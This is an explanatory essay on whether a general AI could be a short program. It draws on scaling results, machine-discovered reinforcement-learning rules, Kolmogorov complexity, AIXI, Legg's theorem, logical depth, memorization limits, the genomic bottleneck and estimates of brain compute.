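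SimpleFold improved with scale, but the gains shrank. Going from 100 million to 360 million parameters raised its CASP14 score by 0.063. Going from 360 million to 3 billion added only 0.046, even though the largest model also had over four times as much data.

DeepMind itself has kept much of the specialized design in AlphaFold 3. The model also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, according to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of AI in structural biology. Wang and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3 still uses pair records and triangles, although it generates structures by diffusion, a general method also common in image generators.

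Scarce data probably explains part of AlphaFold 2's success. The 160,000 experimental structures amount to about an eighth of the number of pictures in ImageNet, and vision transformers needed tens of millions of pictures to overtake ResNets. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because one structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms. Comparing related proteins also helps get around the shortage, because far more sequences than structures are known. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that methods based on language models tend to do better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins with few known relatives. A decisive test would train both kinds of network on increasing numbers of experimental structures, but laboratories have not produced enough of them.

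### When a built-in assumption is worth having

Welling's argument about bias and variance explains most of these results. As an invented example, suppose that a network with a built-in assumption has an error of 2 + 20/*m* percent, where *m* is the number of training examples in millions, and that a network without it has an error of 80/*m* percent. The 2 is error that more data can't remove, because the assumption is slightly wrong. With 10 million examples, the errors are 4% and 8%, so the assumption halves the error. At 30 million they are equal, and at 100 million they are 2.2% and 0.8%.

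If the assumption were exactly right, the 2 would disappear and the first network would always have a quarter of the other's error. More data would still make the difference too small to matter. Convolution seems close to this case, since it lost its advantage without becoming a clear handicap.

Building an exact assumption into a network can reduce the compute needed even when it no longer reduces the data needed. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* compares transformers with and without built-in symmetry at predicting how solid objects interact. The built-in symmetry reduced the amount of data needed, but the networks without it could catch up by training for long enough on altered copies of the examples. The networks with built-in symmetry still did better at every compute budget tested.

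The value of an assumption depends on its accuracy and on the cost of the data and compute that would replace it. Determining each new protein structure takes laboratory work, whereas a computer can check a program automatically, which makes it easier to use compute for training in programming. Even in programming, compute has not always been the cheapest way to improve a model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the IOI 2025 score of Ficek and colleagues' smaller model from 130 points to about 149, counting one attempt per problem. Training the model to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions from another model raised its score to 280.

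AlphaFold 2 counts somewhat against Sutton's argument, but it doesn't do much to support a compact AGI. Its built-in reasoning about triangles of amino acids is no use for translation or chess. If every field needed its own specialized network, people would have to write a great many, and the result would look more like Cyc than like Carmack's few tens of thousands of lines of code. Building in knowledge keeps a general system small only if the same assumption is useful in many fields.

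### Learning rules that a machine discovered

The systems above learned much of what they know about their tasks, but people still designed the way they learn. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent's parameters change after it acts and receives rewards. Researchers usually write the rule as a few equations and refine it by trial and error. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their article in *Nature*, describe how a team at DeepMind had a machine find the rule instead:

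1. A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the equations. It starts with random parameters, so the first rule is random too.
2. A large population of agents learns with the current rule, each in its own environment, such as a video game.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform and calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better.
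4. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the new rule.

One version of the rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, came from those games plus two further collections of environments. Oh and colleagues say that the rules beat or compete with the best existing ones on several benchmarks, including games not used in the discovery. The rules also improved when the discovery process used more numerous and varied environments.

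The search that discovered Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a much smaller scale. That is 5,120 core-days, about twice what the largest vision transformer of 2020 needed on the same generation of chip. Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form, and games suit this method because they can supply that much experience.

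Tests by other teams are less one-sided. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for groups of agents, and finds that the difference between them depends on the situation. Tuning both algorithms did not change this. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to revise algorithms that people wrote, and reports a median improvement of about 40% over SAC, a standard algorithm, on 17 simulated control tasks. The gains ranged from 1% to several hundredfold, and the comparison used the team's own version of SAC. Because the search started from a human design, the result is weaker evidence that machines can do without one.

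If discovered learning rules keep outperforming human-designed ones, that will count against the expectation that AGI depends on researchers' cleverness in designing a learning algorithm. Some human design would remain, since Oh and colleagues had to invent the search procedure and ways to fit it into the available memory. But Yudkowsky expected people to write the central algorithm themselves, and here a search with a lot of compute found a rule that did at least as well as human-designed ones on many tasks.

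A discovered rule could still be short. Oh and colleagues found that theirs also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search, so a rule doesn't have to grow with the agent it trains. DeepMind has published the parameters of Disco103, so a small team can use the rule without repeating the 5,120 core-days of search.

The number of parameters in the meta-network matters less to the rule's description length than it seems to. Oh and colleagues made the whole discovery process deterministic, so running the same program on the same environments produces the same rule. The program and environments therefore fully describe the rule, and its Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than their combined length. The compute needed for the search doesn't count toward that complexity.

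People may also be able to replace a learned rule with something simpler. In earlier work on simulated robots, researchers trained a network to supply one part of an update rule, studied what it had learned, and used this to write a new formula that also performed very well. Oh and colleagues studied the predictions that agents learn to make under a discovered rule, and found that some are about upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future actions will be. This partly explains how the rule works, but designers normally understand an equation much better.

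## Mathematical results on how short an intelligent program can be

DeepMind's discovered learning rule has a short description but took a lot of computation to find. Theorists had shown long before that the tradeoff between length and computation can be far more extreme. With unlimited computation, even general intelligence may need only a very short program.

### Description length

As a formula, the description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string of symbols *x* is

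*K*(*x*) = the smallest *l*(*p*) for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

Here *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program; *p* is a program that prints *x* and stops; and *l*(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Switching to another universal computer or programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two.

A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

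People can show that a string is simple by writing a short program that produces it, but they can hardly ever prove that a string is complex. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that every system of axioms has a limit, often only a few thousand bits, and that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string's shortest description is longer than that limit. We should therefore not expect a proof that a particular large neural network has no short description.

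### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used short descriptions to define an ideal predictor. It gives every program *p* that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2<sup>−*l*(*p*)</sup>, where *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. A program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If a 1,000-bit program is producing the data, the predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence goes on. This is the same kind of loss used for language models, with logarithms to base 2.

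The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended this to an agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It follows the policy *p* that maximizes

Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−*l*(*q*)</sup> × *V*(*p*, *q*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that could be the agent's environment, given its experience so far, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that policy *p* would collect in that environment. The definition fits on one line and contains no facts about the world. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent.

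Even AIXI is at a disadvantage because it has no built-in knowledge. In one of Hutter's examples, only one of many possible actions earns a reward, and the agent gets no hint about which one. If the action is a 40-bit code, any agent without prior information may need about a trillion attempts, whereas someone who knew the code could have built it in with five bytes.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI exactly. A program can keep improving its estimates of Solomonoff's predictor until they settle on the right values, although it can't tell when they have settled. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), no program can do this for AIXI, but one can for a version that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward.

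### Short programs that search for other programs

Other short programs can run, at least in principle. Leonid Levin's universal search works on problems where checking an answer is easy, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs at once, gives each program *p* of length *l*(*p*) bits a share 2<sup>−*l*(*p*)</sup> of the computer's time, checks every output, and stops at the first correct one. If some program would find and check an answer in time *t*, the search takes at most 2<sup>*l*(*p*)</sup> × *t*. This factor stays the same however hard the problem gets, but for a program of only 100 bits, less than 13 letters of text, it is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

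Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this factor with 5. His procedure starts from a slow program or an exact specification of the problem, and does three things in parallel:

1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs. It looks for proofs that some program gives the same answers as the original and never exceeds a stated time limit.
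2. It spends another 10% working out these limits for the input at hand, to find which program promises to finish first.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the most promising program found so far, starting again with twice as much time whenever the program fails to finish.

The total time is at most

5 × *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>*p*</sub> × (time to calculate *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*)) + *c*<sub>*p*</sub>

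where *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) is the proven time limit of any suitable program *p* on input *x*. The constants *c*<sub>*p*</sub> and *d*<sub>*p*</sub> don't depend on the input, so on large enough inputs the procedure is usually only about five times slower than the best program with such a proof. But *c*<sub>*p*</sub> doubles with every extra bit in the proof. By Hutter's formula, a proof of 1,000 bits makes it more than 10<sup>302</sup> steps. Hutter himself calls his bounds on these constants "tremendous".

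He used a similar idea to make a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*. The agent collects all programs within a chosen maximum length *l* and maximum time *t* that come with a proof, also of limited length, that they never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs them all and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. The agent's own length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, but each cycle takes time proportional to 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. If a 200-kilobyte program for AGI exists, about the size of GPT-3's core program in the earlier estimate, setting *l* high enough to include it makes 2<sup>*l*</sup> a number with more than 480,000 digits. The guarantee also excludes any program whose estimates nobody can prove sound, which would probably include every large neural network that companies have trained so far.

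An intelligent program can therefore be short if compute is unlimited. Hutter drew a similar distinction. In theory, he rejects the view of many AI researchers that intelligence combines many methods and much explicit knowledge, because AIXI is simple. In practice, he agrees that developers should supply special-purpose methods, probably many of them, to reduce the computation. The hard part of Carmack's prediction is therefore that an AGI specified in a few tens of thousands of lines could run on hardware people can build.

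Developers can approximate AIXI by giving up some of its generality. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a restricted family of predictors, and its perfect planning with Monte Carlo tree search. The paper calls this the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, and reports encouraging results on several tasks in which the agent did not know the environment in advance. David Silver, a coauthor, later led the work on AlphaGo.

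### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in 2006 whether a predictor that computers can run could be as simple and general as Solomonoff's. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and data it needs. His main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to *n* must itself have a description length of at least about *n*. The proof is short:

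1. Take any predictor and build a sequence by writing down the opposite of whatever it predicts at each step. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong.
2. A program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
3. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor's own complexity is then at least *n*, minus a constant for the extra instructions.

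For example, a predictor that starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat will never learn the sequence 101010… A cleverer predictor can learn it, but there will be a slightly more complex sequence that the cleverer predictor can't learn.

Under the theorem, a predictor has to be complex only if it must learn all the sequences up to a high level of complexity. A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. It makes about half a million mistakes and then no more.

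This seems to conflict with the short search procedures, which can find and use programs much longer than themselves. A second result in Legg's paper resolves the conflict by showing that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* symbols in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each, keeps those whose output matches the symbols seen, and uses the first of them to predict the next symbol.

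That covers practically everything anyone could want to predict. If a sequence takes 10<sup>24</sup> steps per symbol to compute, 2<sup>*n*</sup> is larger than the total from about the 90th symbol on. So only sequences that take extremely long to compute force a predictor to be complex. But the short predictor is also extremely slow. After 90 symbols, a single prediction can take about 6 × 10<sup>54</sup> steps. It also considers a million-bit program only after it has seen a million symbols, so it needs a lot of data to learn anything complicated.

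Legg points out that his proof also works if complexity includes computing time. A predictor that must learn every sequence that can be generated with up to a certain amount of computation per symbol needs about that much computation for each prediction. This is a lower limit on compute only for the worst case, because each symbol of a sequence in the proof is the opposite of what one particular predictor outputs. Most of the world is not arranged to defeat an AGI in this way.

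He also proved that for values of *n* above some limit, probably around 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The obstacle again comes from sequences that are practically impossible to compute, so it does not stop designers from understanding an AGI that is good at predicting the others.

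### What it takes to describe a trained network

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so its weights have a short description for the same reason as DeepMind's discovered learning rule:

*K*(weights) ≤ *l*(training program) + *l*(rules of Go) + *l*(random seed) + a constant

The random seed is a short number from which a computer can generate all the apparently random choices in training. Suppose the program, rules and seed together take up one megabyte and the weights take up 100 megabytes. The weights can then be described in a hundredth of their length, but recovering them from that description means repeating the training run, which would take the 2008 desktop in the earlier example nearly 90,000 years.

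The equation assumes that the run is exactly repeatable. The real run probably was not, because thousands of chips would finish their games in a slightly different order each time. An exact description of its weights would have to include that order too. A run with a fixed order would avoid this, and its network should play about as well.

For a language model, the recipe also has to include the training text, which for Chinchilla was 1.4 trillion tokens. A model that predicts text can also compress it, and at Chinchilla's final loss of about 1.97 nats (2.8 bits) per token, the whole text would compress to about 500 gigabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Listing its weights would therefore take less space than giving the recipe, the opposite of the result for AlphaGo Zero.

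Most of those 500 gigabytes are details of the text that the model could not predict. Finzi and colleagues describe a rough way to estimate how much it learned, which is to add up the loss in excess of its final value over the course of training. If Chinchilla's loss averaged 0.1 nats above its final value, for example, this would come to about 25 gigabytes. On this estimate the network holds much less information than its size suggests, but still about 125,000 times as much as a 200-kilobyte program.

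Because the training text already exists, it is reasonable to count only the training program when asking how much the developers have to write, but less reasonable when asking how much knowledge the system needs. Hutter considers a similar case, in which people give AIXI a set of special-purpose algorithms as its first input, and says it would be cheating to claim that the agent had none.

### Logical depth

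The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the gap between how short an object's description is and how much work it takes to produce the object. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history.

According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, Bennett first considered measuring an object's depth by the running time of the shortest program that produces it. But a program only a few bits longer might be much faster, so a later version of the definition allows for this. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits.

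A string of zeros is shallow, because the short program for it is also fast. Coin tosses are shallow too, since a program that lists them is fast and nobody can shorten it. The second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, and the obvious short program has to calculate the first million digits first. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

A program that lists AlphaGo Zero's weights produces them almost at once, but replacing the list with the recipe would make the program 99 megabytes shorter. If every other program that produces the weights quickly could be shortened by a similar amount, the weights are deep. This is plausible but unproven. Even a proof would apply only to these particular weights, and a different network that plays equally well might be much easier to produce.

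*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), a blog post by Bennett, makes the same point on a larger scale. If every accident in the history of the earth were replaced with the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program could reproduce the whole history. All living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be about as deep as they are now.

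Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones and that a fast random process is very unlikely to, a result called the "slow growth law". But a deep object is easy to copy. A single bacterium can soon fill a flask of nutrient with bacteria, although sterile nutrient can't quickly turn into bacteria by itself.

If the contents of an AGI are deep, the law implies that a simple seed AI would have to compute for a long time or get its depth from somewhere else. The most obvious source is human writing, which contains the results of a very long history. A system that reads it can use those results without repeating the work. This fits Hanson's view that an AI would have to inherit human content, although nobody has measured the depth of a library or a mind.

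Finzi and colleagues' measure, epiplexity, adds a limit on computing time to description length. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the epiplexity. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how patterns of cells change on a grid. An observer with unlimited compute needs only the rules, but one with less compute does better to learn which shapes tend to appear and how they move, which takes a longer program.

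This suggests that a design may need more memory to run on little compute, since a system that can't work everything out from first principles has to store more. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that the brain looks up stored answers. The mathematical support for large effects is limited so far. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which they say is far less than the growth they see in some natural data.

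### Why stored knowledge may have to be large

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from general principles, so a system that knows a great many unrelated facts of this kind needs enough memory to hold them. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that accurate classification can similarly require memorizing the labels of some training examples. In his sense, a system has memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it otherwise.

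His argument is about data with a long tail, in which a large share of cases belong to types that are individually rare. Suppose 10,000 rare species of bird each make up one in 100,000 photographs, and so 10% together. In a training set of 100,000 photographs, about 3,700 of these species will appear exactly once. The training set doesn't show whether such a photograph is typical of its species or mislabeled. But a system that ignores every label it has seen only once will do badly on those species, which make up 3.7% of future photographs. If one example is usually enough to recognize a species, memorizing these labels is worth the risk that some are wrong.

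*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later result in information theory where memorizing one-of-a-kind examples is also necessary. It notes that these theorems rely on particular settings and that it is unclear how well they apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps a system handle new cases by combining rare things it has memorized.

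Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a network can store by training transformers on invented facts, and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives their figures as 2 bits after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the test in which the facts are short biographies with random details. Each contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name, so a network with a million parameters could hold about 42,000 of them at 2 bits per parameter.

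Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, which leaves nothing to generalize from, GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On growing amounts of real text, the models memorized until their capacity was full, then memorized less and began to generalize. Limited memory can thus push a network toward general rules, which gives some support to the hope for a small AGI.

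Broad factual knowledge still takes a lot of storage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after seeing each one 100 times. At two bytes per parameter, that is about two terabytes. More repetitions would probably reduce the number of parameters, and a database stores the same facts in less space. But no method could store the facts in less than their description length, which for random biographies of eight billion people would be about 48 gigabytes.

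These figures do not set a minimum size for AGI, because no human knows all of Wikidata. An AGI could look up most facts when it needs them, as people do, although those facts would still have to be stored somewhere else. How much it must keep in its own memory depends on how many rare cases it has to handle quickly and without help, and mathematics can't determine that number.

### The kinds of compactness that remain possible

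The theorems show that general methods of learning and search can be very short, which removes one possible objection to short code. They do not show that a short program could produce an AGI with a practical amount of compute. There is a firm limit on how small the memory can be, but only once we specify which unrelated facts the system must store.

Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the compute needed for human-level ability, and such a proof may be a long way off. Bennett points out that, because of an open problem in the theory of computation, nobody can even exhibit a system that provably generates more depth than some fixed power of the memory it uses. So Yudkowsky's desktop estimate remains mathematically possible, though these results don't make it likely.

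None of the theorems measures the number of key ideas a design needs. AIXI combines two older ideas, Solomonoff's theory of prediction and the theory of rational decisions, so a few ideas can be enough to define an ideal agent. Building a practical one may take many more. The designers of a short program also may not understand what it produces. Anyone with some training in logic can follow every step of AIXI*tl*, but if it ever selected an intelligent program, its designers might have no idea how that program worked.

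## Evidence from the genome and the brain

Unlike AIXI, the human brain is a general intelligence that runs on physical hardware, and it grows from a fairly small genome. Yudkowsky and Carmack both based their expectations partly on this fact.

### Byrnes's argument for a simple core

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the fullest recent version of the argument. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and he reasons as follows:

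1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes considers it the secret of human intelligence.
2. Even someone who doubts this has to accept that the design of the whole brain fits in the genome.
3. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
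4. The same brain design, without modification, went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to tasks on the African savannah.

Byrnes concludes that such an algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. He guesses that an AGI built on it would need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, both to run at human speed and to train from scratch. He also guesses that getting from the algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions.

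These numbers do not follow from the four steps. Byrnes says the hardware figure rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He also says training would take a thousandth of the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations he estimates were used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. At the speed he gives for an RTX 4090, the card he used in an earlier estimate, that would take a single card more than seven years. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips instead, which could do the work in about three weeks.

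A commenter on the essay objected to the estimate of research time. The commenter wrote that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, but that it still took many years to get from the idea to today's models. The commenter added that the brain seemed far more complex than a language model.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and holds at most two bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about 2,600 times as much.

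However, a trained model's parameters correspond most closely to the pattern and strength of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, rather than to the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much space a list of these connections would take. Picking one target among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 10<sup>14</sup> connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is.

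The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain, not a wiring diagram of one. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes these rules as algorithmic information that governs development and contains no direct description of the finished body. In machine-learning terms, the genome corresponds to the training program, the network's architecture and the assumptions people build in. The adult's synapses correspond to the trained weights, and a lifetime of experience to the training data.

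With this correction, the genome's upper limit is nearly 3,900 times the length of GPT-3's core program, which takes up about 200 kilobytes by the earlier estimate. At 40 characters per line, the genome's 775 megabytes would be about 19 million lines of code, close to Carmack's count for the Chrome browser. Biology provides good evidence that the design of a general intelligence can fit in a program no longer than a large piece of commercial software. For Carmack's much shorter program to be enough, most of the genome would have to be irrelevant or wasteful.

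That may well be true, because genome length is a poor guide to an animal's complexity. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as a human's. But the count leaves out the egg cell, which contains the machinery that reads the DNA. It also leaves out chance and the environment. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that both affect how a brain is wired, so the same genome does not always produce the same brain. Random variation adds bits to a full description of one person's brain, but a designer would hardly need to copy that variation.

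### What animals can do at birth

Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from the small genome. He argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

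On this view, 775 megabytes is small compared with the brain but still leaves room for a lot of built-in knowledge. Zador calls this gap the "genomic bottleneck". He suggests that because so little information can pass from one generation to the next, natural selection favors general wiring rules that work in many situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the genome as a compressed record of earlier generations' experience, which development unpacks into the brain's initial wiring.

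Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested with artificial networks whether a short set of rules can hold this kind of ability. They worked in a loop:

1. They trained an ordinary network for a few steps to recognize handwritten digits.
2. They gave every unit in it a binary label, and trained a much smaller "genomic" network to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joins.
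3. They replaced all the connections with these predictions, trained the large network a little more, and repeated the process.

The large network had about 600,000 parameters and the genomic network about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. A large network with the connections predicted by the genomic network got 94% of digits right without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. Even at 1,038-fold compression, it got 79% right. Shuffling the predicted connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the ability depended on the pattern of connections. In a harder test with color photographs, a network at 92-fold compression reached 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for an ordinarily trained network.

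A short description can therefore hold a specific skill, so a small genome is weak evidence that a brain starts out knowing little. But the brain would have to be compressed several hundred thousand times, far more than anyone has tested here. The experiment also gave little support to Zador's suggestion that the bottleneck makes later learning faster. The networks compressed for photographs performed better at the start but then learned at the same rate as the others. Those compressed for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch, although early layers compressed for photographs helped with house numbers. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also finds that strict compression need not reduce performance.

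Byrnes can accept much of Zador's evidence. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he claims only that large parts of the brain start out producing useless signals and improve through learning, so the other parts could still control a newborn animal's behavior. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His examples are therefore least relevant to humans, the species Byrnes is arguing about.

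Zador and Byrnes disagree about people. Zador notes that a particular area of the human cortex handles faces, and that patients who lose it never fully recover the ability to recognize them. He thinks the genome supplies the scaffolding for such skills and experience fills in the particular faces. If many areas of the cortex have their own scaffolding, a designer would have more to discover than a single algorithm. But Zador also says that visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, which supports Byrnes. The cortex's repeating units are less uniform than people once thought. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the density of neurons varies between species, areas and layers.

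"Learning from scratch" does not mean that the learning algorithm is simple. Byrnes writes that the network's architecture could be simple or incredibly complicated. The case for simplicity has to come from the uniformity of the cortex and the size of the genome.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The comparison with chimpanzees has better support. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count the neurons in whole brains and used it to compare species. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, by her and her colleagues, the human brain follows every scaling rule they have found for primates, including the one relating brain mass to number of neurons. The human brain stands out in its total number of neurons. People have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

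If this is right, human intelligence did not require a fundamentally new kind of brain. Zador goes further and says there is no evidence that the human brain uses any biological principle that a mouse's lacks. That fits the expectation that only a few key ideas are needed, at least for the step from other mammals to people. But it also closely resembles Sutton's lesson, because the visible change is that an existing design got bigger.

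More neurons alone are not enough for human-level intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. The human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, compared with 6 to 11 billion in other large-brained animals such as elephants and whales. Neuron counts also don't measure small changes in how neurons connect, so a few important design changes since the human lineage split from chimpanzees remain possible.

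Hanson's explanation of the human lead creates a different problem for Byrnes. If people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they accumulate culture, the small genetic difference shows only how little genetic change culture requires. A person who grew up alone would not invent rockets. Byrnes does have a counterexample in language, because children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language can create one together, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. So brains can produce some complex knowledge without inheriting it, but science took far longer and many more people.

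### How much computation a brain does

Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so any estimate of the brain's computing power depends on a translation. The most thorough attempt is a report for Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

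- The method he trusts most counts signals. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If modeling one such event takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.
- Another method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up from it.
- A third uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit, which gives an upper limit.
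- The last one, which he discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at less than 10%.

Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He uses the low end of Carlsmith's ranges and gets at most 10<sup>14</sup>, which he considers very conservative because a computer need not imitate neurons to run the same algorithm. He compares the brain to a 1990 game console that ran at 3 megahertz. Perfectly imitating the console's circuits strained a 3-gigahertz computer, but less exact programs ran its games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. The comparison shows that exact imitation can take far more computation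 than necessary, but nobody knows which details of a neuron can be left out.

Other estimates are higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> but says there is no canonical answer, since counting the brain's slower chemical processes as computation raises the total by orders of magnitude. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives estimates of up to 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The lower of its two calculations assumes neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest their recovery time allows, whereas Carlsmith assumes an average of once a second or less. The lower result is therefore closer to a maximum than to what brains normally do.

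The table multiplies each estimate by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get the computation in a lifetime of learning.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, upper limit | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup>–10<sup>26</sup> |
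| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 6.24 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Training GPT-3 took about a third of Carlsmith's central estimate of a lifetime's computation. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 20 times that estimate. If the estimate is right, compute on the scale of 2022 is enough to train a general intelligence from a starting design as good as the brain's, and today's largest training runs use more than enough. If the highest estimate is right, even GPT-4 used less than a hundredth of a lifetime's computation.

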